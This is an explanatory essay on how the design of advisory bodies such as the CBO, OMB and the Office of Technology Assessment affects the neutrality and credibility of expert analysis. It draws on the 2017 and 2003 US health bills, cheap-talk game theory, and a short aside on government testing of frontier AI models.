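# Neutral and partisan expert advice in government: how the design of advisory bodies affects the credibility of technical analysis

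## Government advisers and the meaning of neutrality

Governments employ experts to estimate what a law will cost, how fast an economy will grow or what a new technology will do. Some advisers work for one elected leader, and others serve a whole legislature. Their work is technical, but it affects whether politicians succeed, and political scientists have argued for half a century about how close advisers should be to politicians. Two American health bills, fourteen years apart, show why politicians pressure analysts.

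### Two bills and their estimates

In June 2017 Republican leaders in the US Senate wanted to pass the Better Care Reconciliation Act, which would have undone much of President Obama's health insurance law. Two days before voting was due to start, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, published *H.R. 1628, Better Care Reconciliation Act of 2017* (2017). It estimated that the bill would leave 22 million more people uninsured by 2026 and reduce the federal deficit by $321 billion over ten years. The next day the Senate majority leader, Mitch McConnell, postponed the vote. By then at least five of the 52 Republican senators opposed opening debate, according to The Vindicator's *Facing defections, Senate GOP leaders delay health care vote*, and three were enough to block it.

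Desjardins (2017), in *GOP leaders delay Senate health care vote. What happened?*, called the CBO estimate "clearly a massive factor" after a day of talking to senators and their staff. Senator Bob Corker told her that he had read it at four in the morning and then suggested that CBO's analysts come to the Republican senators' lunch, where their answers took up most of the 90 minutes. The estimate hastened the bill's failure, but Desjardins also reported that the bill was losing support before the estimate appeared and that doctors, patients and constituents were lobbying hard against it.

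In 2003 Congress was considering a prescription drug benefit for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. CBO estimated that it would cost $395 billion, while Richard Foster, chief actuary of the agency that runs Medicare, estimated $534 billion. Government Executive's *Medicare actuary details threats over estimates* (2004) reported Foster's later testimony that the head of his agency, Thomas Scully, had threatened to fire him if he answered requests for estimates from members of Congress. Congress passed the bill before Foster's estimate was made public. Charles Rangel, a senior Democrat who opposed the bill, said that the estimate would have defeated it. He was guessing, but his guess is plausible. Some conservatives had agreed to support the bill only on a promise that it would cost less than $400 billion, and thirteen in the House had said they would vote against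 it above that figure, according to California Healthline's *CMS Actuary Told To Withhold From Lawmakers Cost Estimates*.

Scully could threaten Foster because Foster worked for him, but McConnell could not dismiss CBO's director on his own. In political science terms, Scully was Foster's principal, meaning a politician or body that an adviser answers to and that can reward or punish the adviser.

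### The American advisory bodies

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is a legislative support agency, an expert office that serves a whole legislature. Congress created it in 1974 to project the federal budget and estimate the cost of bills. It makes no recommendations. Its first director, Alice Rivlin, warned her staff in a memo that if they appeared to take sides, nobody could trust their information.

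Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) under a 1972 law to analyze the likely effects of technologies and the options policymakers had for dealing with them. Its governing board had six members of Congress from each party. The OTA produced about 750 studies before Congress stopped its funding in 1995.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending, evaluates programmes and gives legal opinions, including one on the Medicare affair. That opinion, *Department of Health and Human Services--Chief Actuary's Communications with Congress* (2004), concluded that the health department could not lawfully use its funds to pay an official who had stopped an employee from giving Congress cost estimates. The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, answers members' questions and writes background reports for them. It also found that the administration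 had been wrong to keep the estimate from Congress, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Former Medicare Chief Should Repay Salary, Office Says*.

The president has a separate set of advisers. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which began in 1921 as the Bureau of the Budget, assembles the president's budget and reviews what the departments want to spend and regulate. Pfiffner (2022) writes in *OMB, the Presidency, and the Federal Budget* that it has played a growing part in defending the president's priorities in Congress since its reorganisation in 1970. The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which dates from 1946, consists of three economists with a small staff. It advises the president and helps to write an annual report on the economy. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Congress created in 1976, is the president's staff office for science. The president also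 appoints the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a part-time panel, mostly scientists and business executives from outside government.

Many other countries have given part of this work to a fiscal council, a public body, separate from the finance ministry, that makes or checks official budget forecasts.

### Neutral, accurate and credible

An adviser is neutral when their findings do not depend on which politician or party they help. The test is whether the estimate for a bill would have been the same if the other party had sponsored it. Neutrality is different from accuracy, which is how close an estimate comes to what later happens.

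Suppose a government proposes a childcare grant. The budget office assumes that 60 per cent of eligible families will claim it, the rate it uses for every new grant regardless of who proposes it, and estimates a cost of $6 billion a year. An opposition adviser, told to make the scheme look unaffordable, picks the highest published claim rate, 80 per cent, and announces a cost of $8 billion. The scheme becomes law and 80 per cent of eligible families claim the grant, so the partisan estimate was correct and the neutral one was too low.

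A single outcome is therefore poor evidence about a forecaster's conduct. A long run of forecasts is better evidence, since partisan errors should favour the party that the forecaster serves. But a neutral forecaster's errors can also favour one party. An office that underestimates claims for every grant will, year after year, make the plans of whichever party proposes more grants look less expensive. It passes the test of neutrality because it treats both parties' grants alike, but the other party will still feel cheated.

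CBO and Foster differed by $139 billion on the cost of one Medicare law, so at least one of them was badly wrong, even without political interference in their estimates. CBO does not promise accuracy. In 2017 it said it aimed to produce estimates in the middle of the distribution of possible outcomes. It acknowledged that its starting projections, from March 2016, probably overstated how many people would enrol in the insurance marketplaces under existing law, but said the number of uninsured people would almost surely rise.

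Credibility is the extent to which users, including those whom a finding hurts, accept it as an honest and competent estimate. Democrats had good reason to like the figure of 22 million, so their praise is weak evidence of its credibility. The reaction of Paul Ryan, the Republican Speaker of the House, is more informative. According to KFF Health News' *In Face Of Mounting Dissension, McConnell Blinks And Delays Health Bill Vote*, Ryan responded to a White House attack on the estimate by expressing confidence in the integrity and impartiality of CBO's director, Keith Hall. However, Ryan was defending Hall more than the estimate, and this was easier to do because Republican leaders had hired Hall themselves in 2015.

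Politicisation means shaping an adviser's staff, questions, findings or publications to serve a politician's or party's interests. The remedy depends on which of these is politicised. A president politicises staff by choosing analysts for loyalty. Politicising the questions is subtler, because every answer may still be honest. If Congress had asked CBO only how the 2017 bill would affect the deficit, CBO would have reported a saving of $321 billion and nothing about the uninsured. Politicising findings is the crudest method, since someone must alter a figure or pressure the person who produces it. Scully left Foster's figure unchanged and interfered with its release instead. *Statement of Dara Corrigan*, which reports on the inspector general's investigation, confirmed that the agency had withheld some estimates of the Medicare bill's total cost from congressional staff.

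Politicians' partisan use of a finding may damage an adviser's reputation, but it is not evidence that the adviser distorted the analysis. When he retired, Foster complained in KFF Health News' *Retiring Medicare Actuary Reflects On The Politics Of Health Care Spending* that much of the demand for his office's work came from people who wanted only to praise their own proposal or condemn somebody else's.

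### Neutral competence and responsive competence

Neutral advisers need not keep away from politicians. The political scientist Hugh Heclo gave the classic ideal of neutral competence its usual definition in a 1975 article about the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB). He defined it, as quoted in a Cato Institute essay, as giving cooperation and independent judgment to partisan bosses while remaining "sufficiently uncommitted to be able to do so for a succession of partisan leaders". Such an official helps the politicians in office, tells them what they would rather not hear, and does the same for their successors with equal candour.

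The old Bureau of the Budget was the model. Franklin Roosevelt filled it with career staff. According to the Miller Center's *'The instruments with which to work'*, it grew from barely 40 professionals in the mid-1930s to nearly 600 after a decade inside the Executive Office of the President. Its staff saw themselves as serving the presidency as well as the president.

Terry Moe argued in 1985 that modern presidents have little reason to want such a staff. Lewis (2009) sets out Moe's reasoning in *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency*. The public holds a president responsible for the whole government's performance, but career officials may not share his aims or respond to his direction. Presidents are also politicians first, so they care less about an organisation's general effectiveness than about whether it serves their political needs. They inherit most of the machinery of government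 and can seldom rebuild it, so they move decisions into the White House, where everyone serves at the president's pleasure, and put appointees into more posts elsewhere. They want what Moe calls responsive competence, which is expert service directed to the current president's goals.

Moe's position has a good democratic argument behind it, since voters chose the president, not the analysts. Most policy decisions involve value judgments that expertise cannot settle. The Cato Institute essay cites the federal public health agency's advice during the COVID-19 pandemic, which repeatedly ignored economic consequences, as an example of experts going beyond what they knew. An adviser who understands a leader's goals is also more likely to work on the right problem. The political scientist Francis Rourke observed that neutral competence has been most acceptable to presidents with modest ambitions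 for change. A president who wants to change a great deal will suspect a cautious career official of sabotage.

Politicisation may erode an agency's competence. Lewis reviews research in which appointees often arrive poorly prepared and leave early, while career staff grow cynical about the turnover. An agency that has lost its skill is also hard for a president to steer, so politicisation can defeat its own purpose. Lewis adds that presidents appoint people partly to reward political supporters. Between 2000 and 2004, under George W. Bush, the share of managers who were appointees rose by six percentage points in agencies that experts rated as liberal, which fits Moe's account of a president seeking control. But it also rose by two points in conservative agencies, which Bush had less need to control, compared with one point in moderate ones. Lewis interprets this as patronage. The gap between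 one point and two is weak evidence for that, and his data cover agency managers in general, with no separate test of advisers.

Heclo and Moe disagree about facts as well as values. They differ on whether a leader can get candid analysis from people chosen for loyalty, and whether career staff will work as hard for a president whose aims they dislike. The growth of Roosevelt's bureau suggests that career staff could be valuable to a president with large ambitions, so the two ideals may not be strict alternatives.

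Interviews with 50 officials for the Cato Institute essay suggest that each ideal is followed in a different office. Analysts at OMB described something close to responsive competence, at least before the first Trump administration shut them out of decisions. Economists at CBO said they gave Congress the best analysis they could and left the choice to Congress. Such self-descriptions are weak evidence of how people behave, but they do show what each office expects of its staff. Moe's argument is hard to apply to Congress, because an office that serves hundreds of members has no single leader whose goals it can respond to. Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, bases a theory of expert behaviour on that difference.

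### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

A finding can be neutral and believed but still go unused. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) separate three judgments that users make about expert information. Salience is the information's relevance to the user's decision, which depends on timing as much as subject. Credibility, as they use the word, is scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. Legitimacy is the user's sense that the process was fair and took account of the views and interests at stake. Their better-known article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), argues that expert work is more likely to have an effect when its organisers attend to all three at once.

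Their sense of credibility is narrower than the one given above. In their terms, a senator who thinks CBO's model is crude doubts its credibility, while one who thinks CBO listened only to the other party doubts its legitimacy. Either senator may refuse to accept the estimate as honest and competent, so either doubt can damage credibility in the broader sense.

Cash and colleagues argue that information must meet a minimum standard of credibility, relevance and legitimacy, and that a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was a large scientific exercise, but its intended readers, the parties to the biodiversity convention, mostly ignored it because it addressed questions that did not interest them. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries objected to how few of their own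 scientists took part.

There are also trade-offs among the three. Involving decision-makers makes the work more relevant but can make it look tainted. Isolating the experts protects their scientific standing but can leave them answering questions that nobody in power has asked. Heclo and Moe's disagreement is close to this one. Cash and colleagues drew their cases from water management, farming research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries, so their framework offers useful terms for discussing budget offices, but the cases don't establish that it applies to them. One of their observations does transfer readily: most users cannot check technical work themselves, so they judge it by who took part, how the process ran, and whether the organisation has been right before.

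### Testing AI models, and what a designer can vary

Governments now also employ people to assess frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at the time of the assessment. Model evaluation is structured testing of what such a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. The testers first need access to the model, ideally before its release. They set it dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, and compare its results with those of earlier models or human experts. They also try to trick it into giving help that its developer has trained it to refuse, and they watch what it does when it has tools and little supervision. Then they report to the developer, to ministers and sometimes to the public. A bad result may delay a product and help a competitor. It may also embarrass a minister who has promised light regulation, while a good result may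 embarrass one who has promised strict rules. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this work. The Commerce Department changed the center's name and mission in 2025.

Whoever designs an advisory body, for budgets or for AI, must decide how many principals it will have and whether they come from one party or several. The designer must also decide who appoints the head, for how long, and with what removal protection, meaning a legal rule that limits who can dismiss an official and when. The choice of funder matters too, because a funder can stop supplying money, as Congress did with OTA.

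The mandate determines which questions the body must answer, which it may take up on its own initiative, and whether it may make recommendations. Publication rules determine whether a finding can reach opponents without a politician's permission. This was the problem in 2003, when Foster had the data but wasn't allowed to share his results. The body also needs access to information. An AI evaluator, for example, may have full permission to publish but still depend on a company for the model it is supposed to test.

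## Why answering to many politicians should produce neutral analysis

The number of politicians an adviser answers to may matter more than who they are. An adviser who answers to one politician does well by serving that politician's goals, but an adviser who answers to several who disagree cannot please them all, and may do best by favouring none of them.

### Bimber's theory

The political scientist Bruce Bimber developed this idea in a doctoral thesis, *Institutions and information* (1992), and then in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*. He argues that experts' strategies depend on the structure of the institution around them, and that a legislature produces patterns which scholars of the executive branch have overlooked. He disputes the prevailing view that experts who work close to politicians become politicised because politicians want support for their positions. His main evidence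 is the history of OTA, which he compares with CBO, GAO and the Congressional Research Service.

Bimber treats neutrality as a strategy and connects it with both party politics and committee politics. Analysts can follow this strategy without being unusually principled, as long as they recognize what helps their office survive.

A general argument for the strategy starts from an advisory office's dependence on other people for annual funding, good staff, access to data and questions worth answering. In the US Congress, two chambers, two parties and many committees share control over these. One committee may ask for a study while another sets the office's budget, and the party that runs both may lose its majority at the next election. Bimber (1991), in *Information as a Factor in Congressional Politics*, had already pointed to research suggesting that the structure of Congress affects the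 value of information there.

If the office shades an estimate to help the chair of one committee, other members will learn or suspect that its figures depend on who is asking, and some of them will vote on its budget. The chair also gains less than he hoped, because he could have had a flattering figure from a lobbyist or his own staff. Unlike them, the office can give him a figure that the other party will accept, but only while it has no reputation for doing favours.

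The office also has to show its neutrality to members who cannot check its work. It can ask reviewers from both sides to comment on a draft, publish its methods, apply the same rules to every bill and decline to make recommendations. These habits make distortion harder to hide, but an office can also adopt them for show. Its incentive is to look neutral, which leads to neutral conduct only if someone hurt by a finding has the skill and motive to examine how the analysts reached it.

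An adviser to a president has different incentives, because the president alone appoints the adviser, chooses the questions, decides what to publish and can end the appointment. The opposition's distrust does the adviser little harm unless it also harms the president. The adviser therefore has reason to be partisan in public while still being candid with the president in private, since the president has to live with the results of a bad decision and so has reason to want the truth.

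The 2003 Medicare affair only partly fits this account, since Richard Foster produced an estimate that the head of his agency did not want. Presumably Foster's professional standards explain some of the neutrality that the theory attributes to incentives. The effects of standards and structure are hard to separate within one office. Economists at CBO and at the president's Council of Economic Advisers have similar training, so if training alone determined how they behaved, the two offices should be about equally neutral.

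The argument also assumes that legislators value advice the other side will accept, and the evidence on that is mixed. Mclaren's *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?* summarises research finding that congressional committees are less likely to call executive-branch officials as witnesses when the president belongs to the other party. Legislators may be discounting advisers who answer to an opponent, as the theory would suggest, but a chair may also just want to deny the president's officials a platform. If partisan motives determine who is invited, a neutral office cannot rely on its neutrality to get legislators to listen.

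### What a biased adviser can convey

An adviser may be unable to pass on everything he knows, even to a listener who would benefit from it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who advises a less-informed receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The sender faces no penalty for lying, and the receiver cannot check what he says. In the model's equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible truths into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the truth. The receiver can expect to learn more when the two want similar things.

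Suppose a legislative chamber must decide how much to spend on flood defences. The right amount depends on the flood risk, which only the adviser knows. To everyone else, any sum between zero and $10 billion is equally likely to be right. The chamber's loss is the square of the gap between what it spends and the right amount, so missing by $2 billion is four times as bad as missing by $1 billion. The adviser's loss is the square of the gap between what the chamber spends and the amount he prefers, which is $3 billion more than the right amount.

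The chamber can learn nothing from this adviser. Suppose the flood risk is close to zero and he wants the chamber to spend $3 billion. If he reports the risk honestly and the chamber believes him, it spends nothing, which is $3 billion less than he wants. If he gives the same report he would give for any other level of risk, the chamber learns nothing and spends $5 billion, the average of all the possibilities, which is only $2 billion more than he wants. He therefore never admits that the risk is low. The chamber understands this, so it ignores him and spends $5 billion whatever he says.

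An adviser who wants to overspend by only $1.5 billion can credibly report whether the right amount is above or below $2 billion. If he reports that it is below, the chamber spends $1 billion, the middle of that range. If he reports that it is above, the chamber spends $6 billion. When the right amount is exactly $2 billion, he wants the chamber to spend $3.5 billion, which is halfway between those two sums, so he does not care which report he gives. He prefers the low report when the right amount is below $2 billion and the high report when it is above.

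The low report is more useful than the high one because it narrows the right amount to a range of $2 billion, while the high one leaves a range of $8 billion. People often trust an adviser more when he reports something against his known interest, and here they would be right to do so.

The same reasoning gives the largest number of distinguishable messages for any bias. Let the right amount lie between 0 and 1, and let the adviser want an amount b higher than the right one. Consider two neighbouring intervals, the lower of length L and the higher of length M. The chamber responds to each report by choosing the middle of the interval, and the point halfway between the two responses lies (M − L)/4 above the boundary. At the boundary, the adviser is indifferent between the two reports only if that distance equals b, so each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. With N intervals,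 these extra lengths add up to 4b(1 + 2 + ... + (N − 1)), or 2N(N − 1)b. Since the whole range has length 1, the largest number of distinguishable messages is the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

In an invented example that is not from Crawford and Sobel's article, the adviser has two patrons in the chamber. Party A wants to spend $3 billion more than the right amount and party B wants to spend $3 billion less, which are shifts of +0.3 and −0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1. The chamber as a whole still wants the right amount. The adviser gives party A's losses a weight of w and party B's a weight of 1 − w, according to how much each can help or harm him. The weighted total is smallest when spending exceeds the right amount by 0.3w − 0.3(1 − w), so b = 0.3(2w − 1).

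| Weight on party A | Overspend the adviser wants | Distinguishable messages | Chamber's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 billion | 1 (no information) | $2.9 billion |
| 0.75 | $1.5 billion | 2 | $2.1 billion |
| 0.6 | $0.6 billion | 3 | $1.4 billion |
| 0.5 | None | No limit (full disclosure possible) | None |

The typical error in the table is the root mean square error, calculated for the most informative equilibrium available to the adviser and the chamber. They may not reach it, because there is always another equilibrium in which the adviser says nothing useful and nobody listens. Crawford and Sobel found that, before the adviser learns the truth, both sides expect to do better in the equilibrium with the most intervals.

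Neither party in this example wants the chamber to spend the right amount, but honest advice is possible because their wishes cancel out. Very precise advice requires almost perfect balance. To convey ten different messages, the adviser must give party A a weight within one percentage point of one half. But even at a weight of 0.6, advice cuts the chamber's typical error by about half.

The model also supports Terry Moe's case for loyal advisers. Suppose the listener is a president who belongs to party A and makes the decision alone. An adviser who fully shares his goals has no reason to hold anything back, so full disclosure is possible with a single principal. An adviser who wants the amount that is right for the chamber would want $3 billion less than the president does. He would be tempted to understate the flood risk to restrain the president, who would expect this and ignore him. On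 this reasoning, an adviser should share the aims of whoever uses the advice.

Hugh Heclo's defenders can reply that, in the model, every adviser cares about the decision and will distort a report to influence it. An official with neutral competence would not distort the report, and would be useful to any president who could recognise one. The model also covers only a single exchange, so it leaves out how an adviser with a reputation to protect might behave.

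### Speaking to two audiences at once

A legislative adviser speaks to rival politicians at the same time, usually in public. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) asked how the presence of one audience changes what a speaker can credibly tell the other. In their model, the speaker knows which of two things is true. Each audience chooses between two actions and wants its action to fit the truth, and the speaker gains or loses depending on what each audience does.

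In another invented example, an office has found out which of two energy technologies, X or Y, is better. One committee funds X and another funds Y, and each would drop its own technology if it knew the other was better. The office gains 3 points of goodwill when a committee rightly keeps its technology. It loses 1 point when a committee rightly drops its technology, because that committee resents the news. A wrong decision leaves the office's goodwill unchanged.

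In private, the office would always tell the first committee that X is better. If Y is better, the office loses a point by telling the truth and nothing by lying. The committee can work this out, so it ignores the advice, and the second committee ignores advice that Y is better for the same reason. In public, the office has to give both committees the same answer. If X is better, the office gains 3 points from one committee and loses 1 with the other by saying so, a net gain of 2. Claiming that Y is better would lead both committees to the wrong decision and gain the office nothing, so it tells the truth and both committees can believe it.

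Farrell and Gibbons illustrate what they call mutual discipline with a company that wants bond-rating agencies to think it is rich and its trade union to think it is poor. Neither would believe the company in private, but a public statement may be credible because the company's incentives to overstate and understate its wealth offset each other. They suggest that a politician with liberal and conservative constituents may be in a similar position. Mutual discipline is close to Bimber's idea, but it also requires the opposing principals to hear the same answer. A legislative office that briefed each party separately and confidentially would lose this protection.

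A second audience can also do harm. Farrell and Gibbons call it subversion when a speaker would be honest with one audience in private but cannot be credible once another is listening. The writer of a reference may be less frank if the candidate will read it, and heads of state might posture in negotiations if the public could hear them. Similarly, a president's adviser may be less candid if any memo might reach the opposition, which is a serious argument for keeping some advice confidential.

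One of their results appears to favour openness in general. If a speaker would be honest with each audience in private, they will also be honest with both in public, though the reverse does not hold. But the result depends on the model's simplicity. In a student thesis, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) allowed the speaker to have three possible kinds of information instead of two, and found cases in which each audience could learn something in private although nothing was credible in public.

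The result also depends on listeners being unable to verify what the speaker says. Koessler (2008), in *Lobbying with two audiences*, found that mutual discipline disappears when the speaker can certify statements, and that full disclosure may then occur in private but not in public. Budget offices fall between the two cases, because outside economists can check some of an estimate's data and methods, but nobody can verify a forecast until the period it covers has passed.

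Some laboratory evidence supports the basic mechanism. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* reports an experiment in which adding another audience changed communication between speaker and listener in the way the theory predicts. Departures from the predictions tended to disappear as players gained experience. An advisory office has a harder task than these players, who were told how many points each answer would earn.

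Federal advisory committees are panels of outsiders that agencies consult. In *Influence and information in U.S. bureaucracy*, Karty (2001) makes the related argument that balance requirements and other procedural controls increase these committees' credibility, so listeners are less likely to dismiss important information as empty talk.

### When opposed principals fail to produce honest advice

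The office in the energy example has a third option, which is to be vague. Suppose each committee will keep funding its own technology unless somebody shows it to be inferior. If the office is vague, both committees carry on. The office gets 3 points from the committee that is right and loses none from the one that is wrong, whereas an honest report would get it only 2. The office therefore prefers to be vague, even though it could be credible if it spoke plainly.

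Farrell and Gibbons found this possibility in their own model. In their example, a government plans to build a highway through one of two neighbourhoods and wants residents of both to keep investing in their homes, so it may do best not to reveal its choice. The incentive to be vague disappears when both audiences would act on the same assumption without advice. If both committees already took X to be the better technology, silence would earn the office at most the 2 points that honesty earns, and nothing if Y was better. The office would then have good reason to say when Y was better, and the committees would have good reason to believe it. Vagueness therefore benefits the office most when each side will continue its own project unless corrected, which is also when legislators most need a clear answer.

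OTA's reputation suggests that this is a practical danger. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) quotes a 1991 research project by two Washington think tanks, which found that both parties considered the office "highly credible", largely because of its "efforts to avoid taking firm stands on policy issues". But avoiding a stand on policy is different from being vague about facts. CBO makes no recommendations, yet it published a definite and unwelcome figure for the 2017 health bill. An office that must publish a figure cannot protect itself by staying silent, although it could still publish a very wide range.

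Opposition also does little good when one party has most of the power. In the flood example, the adviser conveys no information once party A's weight exceeds about 0.92. Giving both parties equal seats on a board does not guarantee that the adviser weighs their interests equally, because the weights depend on who can cut the budget or end an appointment. Elections may help, because an adviser who expects party B to run the chamber within a few years has reason to consider its interests now. That reason is weak after decades of control by one party.

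Equal weights are not always enough either, because an adviser who splits the difference between two parties will lean towards whichever is further from the evidence. Suppose party A still wants to overspend by $3 billion but party B wants to underspend by only $1 billion. An adviser who gives them equal weight now wants to overspend by $1 billion and can convey just two messages. To be free of bias, the adviser would have to give the moderate party three times the weight of the extreme one.

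Dispersed control does not protect against pressures that the parties share, such as a wish to hide the cost of a popular benefit. If both parties want to overspend by $3 billion, perhaps because all their members have riverside towns to protect, the adviser's bias is $3 billion whatever weight each party carries. Adding more patrons who want the same overspending would not reduce the bias.

Both parties and the analysts may also share a false belief. Crawford and Sobel assume that the adviser knows the truth but may not tell it, whereas real analysts can be sincerely wrong. If a budget office's analysts and both parties' staff all assume that a new technology will spread slowly, nobody has a reason to challenge that assumption. Political opponents examine the parts of an estimate they disagree about, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

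### Do more overseers mean weaker control?

Bimber's theory assumes that when politicians share control of an adviser, each has less power over that adviser. Scholars disagree about whether extra overseers strengthen or weaken a legislature's power over government agencies. Several committees may learn more than a single committee would and catch more misconduct. But they may also struggle to agree, block each other or leave the work to somebody else. A strong majority party might solve these problems by coordinating its members.

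In *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) tested these possibilities by surveying the appointed and career executives who run federal programmes. They tried to reach all 6,690 of them, and a third (2,225, from 128 agencies and bureaus) answered at least part of the survey. The survey covered the Congress of 2007 to 2009, when Democrats controlled both chambers and George W. Bush was president.

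The executives rated how much influence the White House, congressional committees and congressional Democrats had over policy in their agency. Clinton and colleagues subtracted each executive's rating for Congress from the rating for the White House, so scores could range from −4 (total domination by Congress) to +4 (total domination by the White House). The executives also estimated how many committees actively oversaw their agency, choosing from six categories ranging from none to nine or more. The most common answer was three or four.

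Agencies overseen by more congressional committees reported that the White House had more influence relative to Congress. Each step up in the number of committees, such as from one or two to three or four, was associated with a 0.22 rise in the White House's relative influence, or nearly a third of a standard deviation. The difference between having no committees and having nine or more was roughly equivalent to Congress dropping from "a good bit" of influence to "some" while the president stayed at "a good bit". These estimates account for the number of policy areas an agency handled, its ideology and its importance to Bush's agenda. The result was the same when Clinton and colleagues measured the influence of congressional Democrats instead of committees, so the majority party does not seem to have solved the problem.

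The effect was smaller among executives in the same agency, where one more category of oversight was associated with a rise of about 0.07, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Part of the larger gap between agencies may therefore come from differences that the controls did not capture.

Clinton and colleagues found little sign that the causation runs the other way, with more committees getting involved to resist a president who is already taking over an agency. Executives who said that White House involvement was growing did not report more committees, and in the short term each chamber's rules largely fix which committees oversee what. But the survey covers one period of divided government, and it relies on perceptions, with the same people reporting both the number of committees and the balance of influence.

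Bimber's theory depends on why extra committees weaken Congress. If the cause is disagreement among them, their demands may cancel out and leave an adviser free to report the truth. If the cause is only the difficulty of coordinating, many like-minded committees would weaken control just as much without cancelling any bias. Clinton and colleagues could compare the political positions of agencies and their overseers for 30 agencies, 25 of which had at least one overseeing committee to their left and one to their right. The spread of the committees' views had no detectable effect on relative influence, but the number of committees still did. They regard this evidence as weak, but it favours the coordination explanation. An agency that escapes control because its overseers are disorganised may follow its own preferences rather than stay neutral.

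The survey covered executive agencies, where the president can use any influence that Congress loses. Adding congressional overseers may therefore do little to offset the president's influence on an adviser inside such an agency. A legislative support agency has no president above it, so if committees fail to coordinate, majority leaders or the agency's own staff might benefit instead. Clinton and colleagues also note that as the number of committees grows, each has more reason to leave the effort to others. Every committee benefits from being able to consult a neutral office, but each can hope that another will defend the office's budget.

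## The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

Bimber based his theory largely on OTA's history, so the same history is not an independent test of it. It can still show what was needed to build a neutral office and how far neutrality protected that office.

### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the early 1960s Congress was paying for space and weapons programmes that few of its members could judge for themselves. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often took advice on a programme from the scientists who had conceived it and would spend the money if Congress approved it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) quotes similar complaints from members of both parties. In 1972 Representative Chuck Mosher, a Republican, said that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

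Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee, proposed a technology assessment agency in 1967 to give early warning of the harm that new technologies might do. But Keiper (2005) argues in *Science and Congress* that mistrust of the president finally persuaded Congress to act. The Johnson administration had repeatedly misled members about Vietnam, and the Nixon administration was losing credibility while Congress argued about missile defence and supersonic airliners.

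Opponents called the proposed agency the "Office of Technology Harassment". The management writer Peter Drucker predicted a fiasco, arguing that nobody could know the long-term effects of a new technology. Others thought that existing agencies could do the work more cheaply. Critics raised similar objections in 1995, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*.

The 1972 act promised Congress "unbiased" information, but OTA's founders spoke more about independence from the president than about fairness between the parties. These goals can conflict when one party holds the presidency and the other controls a chamber of Congress, because an office built to challenge the president's experts will then often produce findings that help the opposing party.

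### A balanced board and a troubled start

OTA's governing board had three senators and three representatives from each party, plus the director, who had no vote. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate every two years. The board appointed the director for up to six years but could dismiss him sooner, so he answered to members of both parties and had no protection from removal by them.

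The office opened in 1974 with Daddario as its director, and several board members placed their own staff there. Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat who had helped win the office its first funding, chaired the board for two years and became chairman again in 1977. Daddario resigned that May, amid reports that Kennedy had forced him out to make room for an aide. A Republican then left the board, complaining that Kennedy had made it a "one-man operation", and a prominent Democrat on the board accused Kennedy of using it for his own political purposes. Kennedy denied trying to monopolise OTA, and Daddario denied that Kennedy had interfered with his work. Keiper quotes Bimber's judgment that the hiring practices damaged the office's reputation among conservatives and among liberals who had no seat on the board.

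Kennedy was accused of politicising the staff, but none of this proves that he changed a finding. A board with equal numbers from each party had not prevented the politicisation, perhaps because members of both parties liked having their own people in the office. When the next director, Russell Peterson, ended the practice, two board members objected, both powerful senators, one from each party. Peterson recalled that one of them threatened to halve OTA's budget, and that he replied he would rather have half the budget and a credible organisation than twice the budget and no credibility.

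Peterson was a former Republican governor of Delaware with a doctorate in chemistry. On the advice of the heads of the national science academies, he had insisted on the power to hire and fire staff before taking the job. But his deputy later said that Peterson's environmentalism was so strong that advocacy overwhelmed objective analysis. Freeing the staff from senators' control had left the office more exposed to its director's opinions. Peterson also drew up a list of research priorities with advice from more than 5,000 outsiders. Its references to population growth and contraception angered Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican on the board. Peterson resigned in early 1979, after less than a year and a half.

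His successor, John Gibbons, was a physicist who had worked on energy policy, and he stayed until 1993. He kept the independent staff that Peterson had won. As the office matured, its own analysts took over most of the writing from contractors, and it regularly surveyed committees about what they would need. It published between twenty and thirty reports a year, at around half a million dollars each. In 1979 Jim Sasser, the Democratic senator in charge of its funding, passed on complaints from colleagues that its studies were mediocre and mostly went unused. Five years later the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, judged OTA's quality control as careful as that of GAO and CBO, even though the same paper attacked OTA's work on missile defence.

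### From request to report

In 1983 a congressional committee asked OTA whether polygraphs could detect lies. By law, OTA could start a study only at the request of a committee chair or the board, or on the director's initiative in consultation with the board. A committee's senior minority member could request one only through the chair. In practice OTA also required that member to agree to the chair's request. It usually consulted other interested committees, and then the board had to approve the study.

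A small staff team did the research. For the polygraph study, it reviewed the available scientific literature and ran no experiments. On most large studies, OTA also appointed an advisory panel that included people who disagreed with each other. The panel for a 1993 study of the drug industry included economists, activists and drug company officials, both liberal and conservative. Outside reviewers criticised OTA's work, but neither they nor the panel had to reach a consensus. About 2,000 outsiders contributed each year, roughly ten times the number of OTA staff.

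The polygraph team found no scientific support for using the test to screen employees. In criminal investigations, the test detected deception better than chance, but with error rates that "could be considered significant". Congress strictly limited employers' use of polygraphs in 1988, and Keiper credits the study with a large part in that decision.

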